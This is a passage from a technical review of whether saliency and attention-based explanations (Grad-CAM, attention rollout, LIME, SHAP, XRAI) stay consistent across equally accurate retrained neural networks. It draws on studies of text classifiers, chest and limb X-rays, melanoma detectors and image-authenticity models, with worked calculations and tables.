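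When there are two classes, explaining the difference between the "cat" and "dog" scores removes the problem. Explaining the probability p also removes it, but the gradient of p is the gradient of that difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Cai discusses the drawbacks of both scores and proposes a third meant to avoid them.

Grad-CAM's maps do depend on the network's weights, since the method passes the weight-randomisation test. But when the maps of two retrained networks differ, the experimenter should check whether the networks also behave differently. One way is to cover the region that only one map highlights and compare how much each network's probability falls. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph for which Grad-CAM's map closely resembles one made by covering each patch in turn, a much slower method. The covering test depends only on the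 networks' outputs, so it would give the same result for Networks 1 and 2.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each by a list of numbers called a token. In many designs, an additional class token collects information from the patches, and only this token reaches the classifier. *Parameter-Efficient LoRA-GRL Adaptation for Cross-Center Classification of Benign and Malignant Lung Nodules*, a study of lung scans, explains that in this design the patch tokens leaving the last block of layers do not affect the prediction, so their gradients are zero. For Grad-CAM, the study therefore used the second-to-last block, arranged its 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarged the result to 224 by 224 pixels. Maps from the last block would all have been blank, so the maps of any two networks would have agreed perfectly.

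Besides choosing a block, anyone applying Grad-CAM to a vision transformer has to choose what takes the place of the convolutional channels. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists several options, including patch tokens, attention matrices and the outputs of other layers, and notes that the resulting heatmaps are not equivalent. It examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, and only 26 justified their version or cited work that did. Two papers that report the consistency of "Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" may therefore have measured different methods.

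*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) shows how much the stability of explanation maps can depend on the type of network. Its robustness score is higher when maps are less stable. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, scored 0.19 on a convolutional network and 17.18 on the transformer ViT-B/16, but on another transformer, Swin-B, it was as stable as Grad-CAM. A few images with extreme gradients dominate the 17.18 average. The result comes from a single seed and doesn't show how much the maps would change after retraining.

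### Attention weights

Attention maps come from a part of the transformer's own computation. For each word or image patch, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The weight that word i gives to word j depends on how well the query of i matches the key of j:

weight(i, j) = exp(q_i·k_j/√d) / Σ exp(q_i·k_m/√d)

The sum runs over all words m, and d is the length of the keys. This is the softmax again, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for word i is the weighted average of all the values.

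If the match scores, q·k/√d, for the words in "a dull film" are 0, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so an attention map would highlight "dull".

Suppose next that each value is a single number for sentiment. Earlier layers have passed information between neighbouring words, so "film" has also become negative, and the values are 0, −2 and −2. "Dull" and "film" have a combined weight of 0.91, so the output is 0.91 × (−2), or −1.82. If the two words swapped weights, the output would still be −1.82, but the map would highlight "film". Training a network only to predict the sentiment therefore doesn't favour one pair of weights over the other.

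This freedom grows with the length of the text. A two-class classifier with a single attention layer computes its score as a weighted sum of one number per word. For a 179-word review, the 179 attention weights only have to add up to 1 and produce the same score, so they can change slightly in at least 177 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

### Combining heads and layers

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism with different weights. The small language model GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every text. Comparing networks requires a rule for combining each network's matrices into one map.

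Averaging over the heads of a layer is the simplest rule, but it can hide differences. If one head gives two words the weights (0.9, 0.1) and another gives them (0.1, 0.9), the average is (0.5, 0.5). A network whose heads both give (0.5, 0.5) gets the same map.

Layers are harder to combine, because later layers no longer attend to separate words. By the third layer, the token for "film" may contain more information about "dull" than about "film". Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace this mixing with a method called attention rollout. They average the heads of each layer to get a matrix A, replace it with

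Â = 0.5·A + 0.5·I,

and multiply the matrices of all the layers. The identity matrix I stands for the residual connection, which adds each token's previous content to the output of the attention step.

Suppose a two-layer transformer takes a class token and the words "dull" and "film" as input. In the first layer, "film" has an attention weight of 0.8 on "dull" and 0.2 on itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token has a weight of 0.8 on "film" and 0.2 on itself. The table shows the resulting scores for the class token.

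| Map | Class token | "dull" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer alone | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Rollout | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Rollout without the identity matrix | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The second layer's map assigns no weight to "dull". Rollout corrects this, but which word ranks first depends on the assumption that residual connections carry half of the information in every layer, which may not be true of a real network. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of its own approximation, not of how the network's internal states develop.

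Abnar and Zuidema tested the method on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They compared each map of the final layer with two other measures of importance. The first, blanking out, replaces one word at a time with an unknown-word marker and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. The second, the input gradient, measures the effect of small changes to a word's representation. They also used the input gradient on DistilBERT, a language model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Their second method, attention flow, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the greatest possible flow from each word.

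| Final-layer map | Correlation with blanking out, verb task | Correlation with gradient, verb task | Correlation with gradient, sentiment task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout does clearly better on the verb task, but on the sentiment task all three maps are almost unrelated to the gradient. A method that works on one network may therefore not work on another.

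Rollout also gives the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it cannot show which regions support "cat" and which support "dog". A version that multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score before averaging the heads can separate classes. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) shows it highlighting rice for one class and noodles for another in the same photograph. But using gradients brings back the dependence on the choice of score.

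Rollout multiplies many averaging matrices, which tends to even out its maps. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, it had a robustness score of 0.09 on ViT-B/16, which is very stable, but its maps were nearly flat, so they would look similar whatever the networks had learned.

### Does attention explain predictions?

The freedom in the weights led to a dispute. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained text classifiers, question-answering models and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text forwards and backwards, with a single attention layer that then combines the words.

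They first compared attention weights with input gradients. Mean Kendall correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. This fits the example of "a dull film", since attention is a poor guide to the input once each position also contains information from other words.

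Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the network had put most weight on the word "waste", but shuffling the weights at random changed its output by a median of only 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and at most 0.69. The divergence between the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), for example, is 0.37. The search often found weights close to the maximum divergence from the original ones.

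Diabetes was an exception. When the network had predicted diabetes from a hospital discharge summary, changing the attention did change the output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words are decisive in these records, which would limit where the network can attend.

Both experiments use a single trained network, so they don't measure variation between models. They show that the prediction doesn't determine the attention weights, so an attention map can't establish that the network made its prediction because it attended to a particular word. They don't show that training would ever produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the network's own attention layer might be unable to compute them.

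In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, which leaves far more freedom than one set of parameters that has to work for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations with gradients but designed new tests for the alternative weights, using binary BiLSTM classifiers.

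One test replaced attention with equal weights for all words and retrained the network. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles about business and world affairs, and from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes records. Where equal weights do as well as learned ones, the data hardly constrain attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that such datasets cannot help settle the dispute, but for a study of equally good models they are the clearest case of underspecification.

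They also trained eight networks with different random seeds to see how much attention varies when no one is trying to change it. The attention weights were surprisingly similar on short film-review excerpts but varied a good deal on records of patients without diabetes. The very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found for these records were therefore less remarkable than they seemed.

The experiment closest to the question of equally good models trained a second network to copy the first network's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. The loss for each text was

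difference in predictions − λ·(difference in attention),

and a larger λ puts more emphasis on different attention. The table shows the alternative with the highest F1 score among those whose attention differed by at least 0.4 on average. In the last column, λ is zero, so those networks had to copy only the predictions.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, alternative | Attention difference, alternative | Attention difference, λ = 0 |
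|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 | 0.098 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 | 0.056 |
| Short review excerpts | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 | 0.075 |
| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 | 0.043 |

Networks with about the same accuracy can thus have very different attention, and here a single set of parameters produces the different attention for every text. On full film reviews, another alternative network reached an attention difference of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905. On the diabetes records, attention could change less without hurting performance, and a difference of 0.646 lowered the F1 score to 0.690.

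The last column suggests that training doesn't usually end at such extremes. Training a network only to copy the original's predictions produced attention close to the original's, even though the loss didn't require it. Ordinary retraining uses the true labels instead of another network's predictions, so it may produce larger differences. A Rashomon set can therefore contain networks with very different attention maps even if a handful of retrained networks have similar ones. To find out how much explanations could vary, an experimenter has to search for the extremes, as Fisher and colleagues do for variable importance.

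Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave the attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word without its context. On full film reviews, this model's F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with the original network's weights, and 0.700 with an alternative network's weights. Results were similar for short excerpts and diabetes records, but on anaemia records the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). Learned attention therefore usually carries some information about which words matter for the task.

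That makes the original weights more useful but not more faithful. A recurrent network can carry the sentiment of "dull" forward and read it at a later word. If the alternative networks do this, their attention correctly shows where they read the information, but not which word it came from. The simpler model can't use these weights because its representation of the later word contains nothing about "dull". Grad-CAM has the same problem when a network shifts its activations to a neighbouring cell.

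Later work narrowed the dispute but did not end it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that attempts to train different attention weights failed for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This fits the count of free directions, since tasks with more possible outputs place more conditions on the weights. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) argues that as long as several sets of weights give the same prediction, nobody can claim that other weights would have changed it. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* still describes the faithfulness of attention as debated.

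### Attention across training runs

In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) made one of the few direct comparisons of attention with other methods across retrained networks. They trained convolutional and recurrent text classifiers with attention, using ten seeds for each setting, and compared attention weights, input gradients and LIME. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important words differed between seeds. If each list of the top 20% of words were chosen at random, about 80% would differ, so the networks agreed much more than they would by chance, but far from perfectly.

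All three methods showed similar patterns of instability. An input gradient depends only on the function a network computes, not on how the network computes it, so the networks must have responded differently to small changes in the words for their gradients to vary. Variation in attention alone could have come from networks computing the same function with different weights.

The differences between explanations in this experiment could have two other causes. Madhyastha and Jain do not report rerunning LIME on the same network, so the LIME figures combine variation between networks with variation between LIME runs. They also did not restrict the comparison to equally accurate networks, so some of the differences may come from worse networks. The standard deviation of the convolutional networks' accuracy was 0.2 points on news articles but 2.7 points on tweets about drug side effects.

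*SEAT* (2022), which proposes a more stable form of attention, also retrained networks with different seeds. On short film-review excerpts and hate speech, the differences in ordinary attention had heavy tails, meaning that for some texts the weights changed a lot between seeds. Wiegreffe and Pinter had found attention robust on such film-review excerpts. Both findings can hold if the weights change little for most texts and a lot for a few, so a study should report the spread across texts as well as the average.

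For transformers, most recent measurements compare attention heads with one another rather than with gradient or perturbation methods. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models of 26 designs from scratch, with 50 seeds for two-, four- and eight-layer designs and five seeds for twelve-layer designs. For each head in one model, they found the most similar head in the same layer of another model, using the cosine similarity of the attention matrices over 100 texts. They then averaged these best-match scores over all the other models.

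In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were the least stable in most of the deeper designs. Replacing the training algorithm Adam with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, made the attention heads of deeper models clearly more stable but hardly changed how well the models predicted text.

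The absolute figures are harder to interpret. Taking the best of eight matches raises the similarity, and so does having attention weights that are never negative. These models also let each word attend only to itself and to earlier words, so the first word gives itself a weight of 1 in every head. In short texts, this alone produces considerable agreement.

That may also affect the finding that stability fell sharply as texts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. For example, one head might always attend to the current token while another spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far. Neither rule changes with the length of the text, but the cosine similarity between the two heads' matrices is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, so part of the fall in stability could come from the measure. A baseline of unrelated heads at each length would show how much.

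Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, was more stable across seeds than the attention heads. They measured the two with different indices, so the size of the gap means little. If the finding holds, different attention patterns can lead to similar internal states, which is another reason not to assume that a change in attention means a change in what the model computes.

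Heads with the same function can also appear in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) studied heads that attend to the previous word. When the same model was trained with different seeds, these heads emerged after about 1,000 steps each time, but their positions in the network varied considerably. Comparing heads by position, such as the third head of the second layer in two models, would therefore exaggerate the variation. Experimenters have to match heads by what they do, as Bali and colleagues did, or combine them by averaging or rollout.

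*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (2025) proposes a measure that connects attention with other explanations. For two models trained with different seeds, it computes the distance between their attention weights and the distance between their explanations on each input, then correlates the two distances. A high correlation means that attention and explanations tend to change on the same inputs, but both could still change drastically, so it doesn't show that either is stable.

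No study yet appears to have directly compared rollout, an input gradient and a perturbation method on one set of equally accurate, retrained transformers. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) provides a protocol for such a comparison. It fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model with different seeds, kept those whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and used only texts that all of them classified alike. To explain the predictions, it used layer-wise relevance propagation, a deterministic method that passes the score back through the network layer by layer, rather than attention.

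Adding attention maps to such a study would take little extra work, but the result would apply only to fine-tuning. All the copies start from the same pretrained model, and the seed changes only the new classification layer, the order of the training texts and dropout. Their attention maps should therefore agree more closely than those of the models Bali and colleagues trained from scratch.

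## What comparisons on images have found

Several groups have retrained image classifiers and compared each explanation method's heatmaps before and after. Most used medical images. A doctor reading such a heatmap wants to know whether an equally accurate retrained version of the network would have produced the same one.

### Three equally accurate melanoma detectors

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. All 30 had the same basic design, but they differed in their training samples and in settings such as the learning rate. Their mean AUC was 85%. (AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random mole.)

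Young and colleagues first ran each method twice on the same network and image. The SSIM between the two maps was exactly 1 for Grad-CAM and 0.92 on average for Kernel SHAP. They then compared three networks with identical AUCs of 85% and found an average variation in SSIM of about 20% for both methods.

The equal figures don't show that retraining affects both methods equally, because only Kernel SHAP's 20% includes noise from random sampling. Subtracting the 8% lost between reruns wouldn't correctly remove that noise, since SSIM losses don't add up as variances do.

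In the same experiment, Young and colleagues also randomised the weights of selected layers. The first step lowered the SSIM by 23% for Grad-CAM and by 17% for Kernel SHAP. The 20% difference between the explanations of equally accurate networks is therefore about as large as the difference between those of a trained network and a partly randomised one.

In one example, one network correctly classified a lesion as melanoma with 99.9% confidence, while another classified it as a mole with 99.6% confidence. The second network's heatmaps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. These heatmaps are a useful warning about the second network, but maps should differ most on images where the networks disagree. The comparison covers only three networks, whose training samples and settings also differed, so it can't isolate the effect of changing the random seed.

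### Chest X-rays: from Grad-CAM to XRAI

Two studies by the same group at Massachusetts General Hospital compared more methods, and a different method performed best in each. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, tested five methods on networks that detect pneumonia. They compared the maps from two separately trained copies of the network InceptionV3, then the maps from an InceptionV3 and a DenseNet121, which has a different design. The two copies of InceptionV3 produced considerably different maps with every method. Across the two designs, Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar by Spearman's correlation.

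The larger study, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), used the same two designs and tested eight methods. It added X-rays of collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and measured similarity with SSIM. This time XRAI scored highest on both diseases, both between copies and between designs.

XRAI divides an image into regions and ranks them by the integrated gradients they contain. The integrated gradients method fades in the image from a baseline, such as a black picture, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

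The change of leader is most likely due to the measure. Both studies include pneumonia X-rays and the same two network designs, although the trained networks differed (InceptionV3 had an AUC of 0.98 in the smaller study and 0.936 in the larger one). XRAI's maps consist of flat regions, and SSIM can be high for two flat regions even when their values differ. If one network's map scores the left half of an image 0.6 and the right half 0.4, and another's does the reverse, Spearman's correlation between the maps is −1. But within either half both maps are flat, so SSIM depends only on their means and is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4/(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.92. It is lower only in patches that cross the border between the halves.

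Rank correlation favours Grad-CAM over methods that score single pixels, because small, irregular changes from pixel to pixel reorder those methods' scores. Arun and colleagues attribute XRAI's stability to the way it merges small regions into larger ones, which evens out differences between networks.

Their supplementary figures make it possible to check how much of XRAI's agreement depends on the networks and on the particular X-ray.

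| XRAI maps compared | SSIM, pneumothorax | SSIM, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained copies of InceptionV3, same X-ray | 0.643 | 0.836 |
| InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, same X-ray | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| InceptionV3 before and after randomising all weights, same X-ray | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| One trained network, different X-rays | 0.631 | 0.646 |

On pneumothorax, two trained copies' maps for the same X-ray agreed hardly more than one network's maps for different X-rays, and less than the maps of a trained network and a fully randomised one. XRAI's first place on pneumothorax is therefore almost no evidence of what the networks learned. On pneumonia, the copies' maps agreed clearly more than the maps in either comparison. The correction for chance described earlier, with different X-rays as the baseline, reduces the agreement score from 0.836 to 0.54.

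Arun and colleagues set a fixed minimum SSIM of 0.5 for stability. Grad-CAM exceeded it on pneumonia, both between copies of the same model and between models of different designs. But Grad-CAM's maps for different pneumonia X-rays had an average SSIM of 0.542, so two maps of the same X-ray that scored just above 0.5 would be no more alike than maps of different X-rays typically are.

The upper threshold is also misleading because it came from networks trained to mark the diseased area. These networks agreed with each other much better than most heatmaps did (0.976 for pneumothorax, 0.802 for pneumonia), but their training data include the location of the disease, which largely determines where their output should be. A classifier is trained only on whether the disease is present, so its labels don't determine which parts of the image it uses. Most of a pneumothorax mask is also blank, and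 blank areas raise SSIM.

The study also measured how well each heatmap located the disease, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every diseased pixel scores higher than every healthy one.

| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI, the best explanation method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of all marked areas in the training and validation data | 0.142 | 0.465 |
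| Network trained to mark the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Grad-CAM did no better on pneumothorax than the average of the marked areas, which is the same picture for every patient, and it did worse than that average on pneumonia. That is a good reason not to use its maps to find disease, but it doesn't prove that they misrepresent what the network relies on. As Arun and colleagues point out, a chest tube suggests a pneumothorax and may lie mostly outside the diseased area. If a network relies on the tube, a faithful map should highlight it.

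All the stability scores come from one pair of networks per comparison, so nobody can say how much they would change with another pair.

### The same tests on limb X-rays

In *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms*, Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues applied these tests to X-rays of arms and hands. They trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121 on a collection of 40,561 images and tested six methods. Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, smoothed integrated gradients and XRAI passed the test between copies of one design. All but smoothed integrated gradients also passed the test between designs.

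Grad-CAM failed the weight-randomisation test here, although it had passed on both kinds of chest X-ray. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Grad-CAM passed only narrowly on pneumothorax, with an SSIM of 0.430 after randomisation against a threshold of 0.435. Venkatesh and colleagues report only passes and failures for these tests, so readers cannot tell a near miss from a clear failure.

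### Telling networks apart by their maps

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, chose a much stricter measure. They fine-tuned copies of DenseNet-121 to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, on chest X-rays, and explained them with SHAP and integrated gradients. For each pair of copies, they then trained a simple classifier to guess which copy a given map came from. If its accuracy is M, then

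consistency = 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|,

averaged over all pairs. Guessing at random gives a consistency of 1, and telling the copies apart every time gives 0.

The consistency was 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for integrated gradients, which corresponds to classifiers that were right about 83% and 92% of the time. On MNIST's handwritten digits, SHAP's consistency was between 0 and 0.07 for single neural networks and 0.94 for support vector machines, an older type of model whose training has essentially one best solution for given data and settings. This control shows that SHAP maps can be hard to tell apart when retraining hardly changes the model. Watson and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from randomness in neural-network training.

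Consistency measures how hard it is for a classifier to separate different networks by their maps, so a consistency of 0.33 does not mean that a third of each map stays the same. If one network always gives a certain background pixel a score between 0.001 and 0.002, and another always gives it between 0.003 and 0.004, no reader would notice the difference. But a classifier can separate the networks by this pixel alone, so their consistency is 0 even if the rest of the maps are identical.

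The measure can also overstate consistency. Random noise in the scores makes systematic differences between networks harder to detect, so a noisier explanation method can appear more consistent. SHAP's higher score is therefore poor evidence that SHAP is more stable than integrated gradients. Another problem is that Watson and colleagues used the classifiers' training accuracy. If that means accuracy on the maps used to fit the classifiers, it makes the networks look easier to tell apart than they are, especially on X-rays, which have far more pixels than MNIST digits.

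### Grad-CAM and LIME on six architectures

Re Depaolini and Hasson made the most detailed comparison of the two methods in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026). They asked whether networks that predict human judgements can reveal which parts of an image people rely on. They used 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how authentic they looked.

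The study used six pretrained networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which was trained on unlabeled images. Each network (the backbone) was frozen, and only a few new layers at the end (the head) were trained to predict the average rating. Each architecture got ten heads.

The heads differed in their starting weights, the order of the training images, and the division into training and validation images. One passage of the paper mentions only the first two differences, but the description of the training and the discussion both include the third. The results therefore combine the effects of the seed and the training sample.

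The table shows how well the maps of two variants of the same architecture agreed, averaged over images. Intersection over union (IoU) is computed on the highest-scoring pixels for Grad-CAM and on the segments with the most positive scores for LIME.

| Architecture | Correlation, Grad-CAM | Correlation, LIME | IoU top 5%, Grad-CAM | IoU top 5%, LIME | IoU top 25%, Grad-CAM | IoU top 25%, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
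| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Random selections would give an IoU of about 0.03 for the top 5% and 0.14 for the top 25%, so all these values are well above chance. Grad-CAM was more consistent than LIME on five of the six architectures. The exception was DenseNet161, where LIME was slightly more consistent by every measure.

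Grad-CAM's correlations of 0.99 are much less impressive because the backbones were frozen. A Grad-CAM map is a weighted sum of channels, and all ten variants had the same channels for a given image, except for some that a later pruning step removed. Otherwise, only the weights could differ. Suppose one channel has activations (9, 1, 0) in three cells and another has (1, 0, 1). A head that weights them 1 and 0.5 produces the map (9.5, 1, 0.5), and a head that weights them 0.5 and 1 produces (5.5, 0.5, 1). The correlation between these maps is 0.99 because the first channel's strong activation dominates both.

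Predictions by two DenseNet161 variants had a higher average correlation (0.90) than those by two VGG variants (0.84), but the DenseNet161 variants' Grad-CAM maps were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.78 against VGG's 0.99. This suggests that agreement between maps does not reflect agreement between the heads.

DenseNet161's low score may have to do with the chosen layer. Each layer of a DenseNet adds a small number of channels to a growing stack, and the head receives all 2,208. Re Depaolini and Hasson applied Grad-CAM to the last layer inside the final block. That layer contributes only 48 of these channels, so the map leaves out most of what the head uses.

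Pruning may also have contributed to DenseNet161's less consistent maps. Before computing the maps, the researchers removed channels from each variant one at a time for as long as this reduced the error on the images to be explained. DenseNet161 lost 41% of the channels in the chosen layer, more than any other architecture. But EfficientNetB3 lost only 8%, and its maps were also less consistent than those of the remaining four architectures, so pruning cannot be the whole explanation.

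For LIME, the agreement between variants also includes the method's own sampling noise. Each explanation estimated the scores of up to 150 segments from 1,200 altered images, and the fitted sum accounted for between 44% and 60% of the variance in the network's outputs, depending on the architecture. If the unexplained part behaves like random noise, the correlation between two runs on an unchanged network is roughly

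(R²/K)/(R²/K + (1 − R²)/N),

where R² is the share of variance explained, K the number of segments and N the number of altered images. With R² = 0.5, this gives 0.89. Unequal sample weights would lower the figure, and fewer segments would raise it. The observed correlations between variants were 0.76 to 0.88, so sampling noise could account for much of LIME's disagreement. It would account for less if all variants were explained with the same altered images. A few reruns on one network would have settled the matter.

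#### Agreement between architectures

To compare architectures, Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each architecture's ten maps and calculated Spearman's correlation between the averages. They also used a third method, which covers a square around each pixel, measures how much the prediction falls, and averages the results for squares 3, 17 and 65 pixels wide. Running it on 60 variants takes about two hours per image, so they applied it to only one variant of each architecture.

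Explanations agreed far less between architectures than within them. On average, Grad-CAM's correlations were low to moderate, LIME's were low, and the covering method's were close to zero except between VGG16 and VGG19 (0.35). Correlations varied widely from image to image, and the covering method's were above 0.5 on some images.

Faithful explanations should show some of this disagreement. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network can predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality. Once the linear effect of quality was removed, the two VGG networks' predictions were unrelated to authenticity, while the other four networks' predictions still had a partial correlation of 0.15 to 0.24 with it. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed most from the others, which fits this finding. But their grid is finer (14 by 14 cells instead of 7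 by 7), so the maps might look different even if all the networks used the same information.

The six architectures also differed in accuracy, with typical errors from 7.1 to 9.9 points on a 100-point scale, so they form a Rashomon set only if the tolerance is generous. The best-matched pair is Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, with errors of 7.1 and 7.5 and almost the same correlation with the human ratings (0.62 and 0.63).

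Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that a network's heatmaps are weak evidence of what people look at, even if the network predicts their ratings well. The weak agreement between architectures supports this conclusion. The consistency of an image's Grad-CAM maps also did not correlate significantly with the error of its predictions in any of the architectures. The strong agreement within architectures is not evidence that maps would stay stable if a whole network were retrained, since that would change the channels too.

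### Locating underspecification in the pipeline

*A Framework for Identifying Underspecification in Image Classification Pipeline Using Post-Hoc Analyzer* (Parajuli and Racharak, 2025) uses LIME and SHAP to find which part of a training pipeline causes equally accurate models to rely on different features. The procedure changes one part at a time and keeps the models that reach a set accuracy. It then explains their predictions on images that all of them classify correctly and measures how much the explanations differ.

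They varied the network design (four per dataset), the training algorithm (four) and the random seed (ten). The datasets were MNIST, ten classes of ImageNet photographs, and photographs of cats and dogs. Within each comparison of designs or training algorithms, test accuracies differed by at most about one percentage point. On all three datasets and with both methods, the explanations changed most when the design changed.

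The experimental setup partly explains this ranking for the photographs, because all ten seeds started from the same pretrained DenseNet121, while the four different designs had no common starting point. But design also mattered most for the MNIST networks, which were trained from scratch.

The framework does not show whether LIME or SHAP is more stable, because it reduces their maps to highlighted areas in different ways. It keeps LIME's top three segments, or the top two for cats and dogs, but keeps all SHAP pixels above 20% of the maximum. When two LIME maps each keep two segments of equal size and share only one, their cosine distance is already 0.5. Parajuli and Racharak acknowledge that LIME's randomness causes slight inconsistencies, but they do not measure that randomness. Their scores for changing only the seed are the most likely to be mostly noise, because the real differences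 are smallest there.

### How much of Grad-CAM's stability comes from coarse maps?

Grad-CAM often looks stable in these studies, and its maps are also unusually coarse. Averaging alone can turn near-disagreement into near-perfect agreement. Suppose two networks' pixel scores consist of a shared part that is constant within each block of pixels and separate random noise. If the correlation between single pixels is ρ, the correlation between averages over m pixels is

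mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

| Correlation between single pixels | Blocks of 4 × 4 | Blocks of 8 × 8 | Blocks of 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The blocks in the last column are as large as the cells of a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid, so two pixel-level maps that look unrelated could agree almost perfectly at that resolution. Real noise is rarely independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging would improve agreement less in practice. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) use this effect in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*. They average scores over regions, rank the regions across a whole dataset, and report that correlations calculated from these rankings are stable across seeds.

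In the chest X-ray data, coarse maps had a higher baseline similarity than fine ones. Between maps of different X-rays, the average SSIM was 0.435 and 0.542 for Grad-CAM but 0.239 and 0.200 for the plain gradient, which scores single pixels. In the melanoma study, one Grad-CAM map covered almost the entire lesion, so networks that used different parts of the lesion could have had the same map.

Coarseness can also make maps less stable. Arun and colleagues note that their networks had a final grid of 10 by 10 cells, so changing one activation can alter a large area of the enlarged map.

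The frozen channels and LIME's sampling noise are better explanations for Grad-CAM's lead over LIME within architectures in Re Depaolini and Hasson's experiment. Coarseness doesn't explain it, because Grad-CAM's grid on VGG has 196 cells and LIME used at most 150 segments, yet Grad-CAM's correlations were 0.99 and LIME's about 0.84. On DenseNet161, where Grad-CAM's grid has only 49 cells, LIME was more consistent.

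Agreement between architectures does fall as the maps become finer, from Grad-CAM to LIME to the covering method. Re Depaolini and Hasson suggest that scoring every pixel may have limited the covering method's correlations. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the largest square covers 8% of the image and moves one pixel at a time, so it gives neighbouring pixels nearly the same score. Since the method depends only on the networks' outputs, its low agreement suggests that the architectures really respond to different parts of the image.

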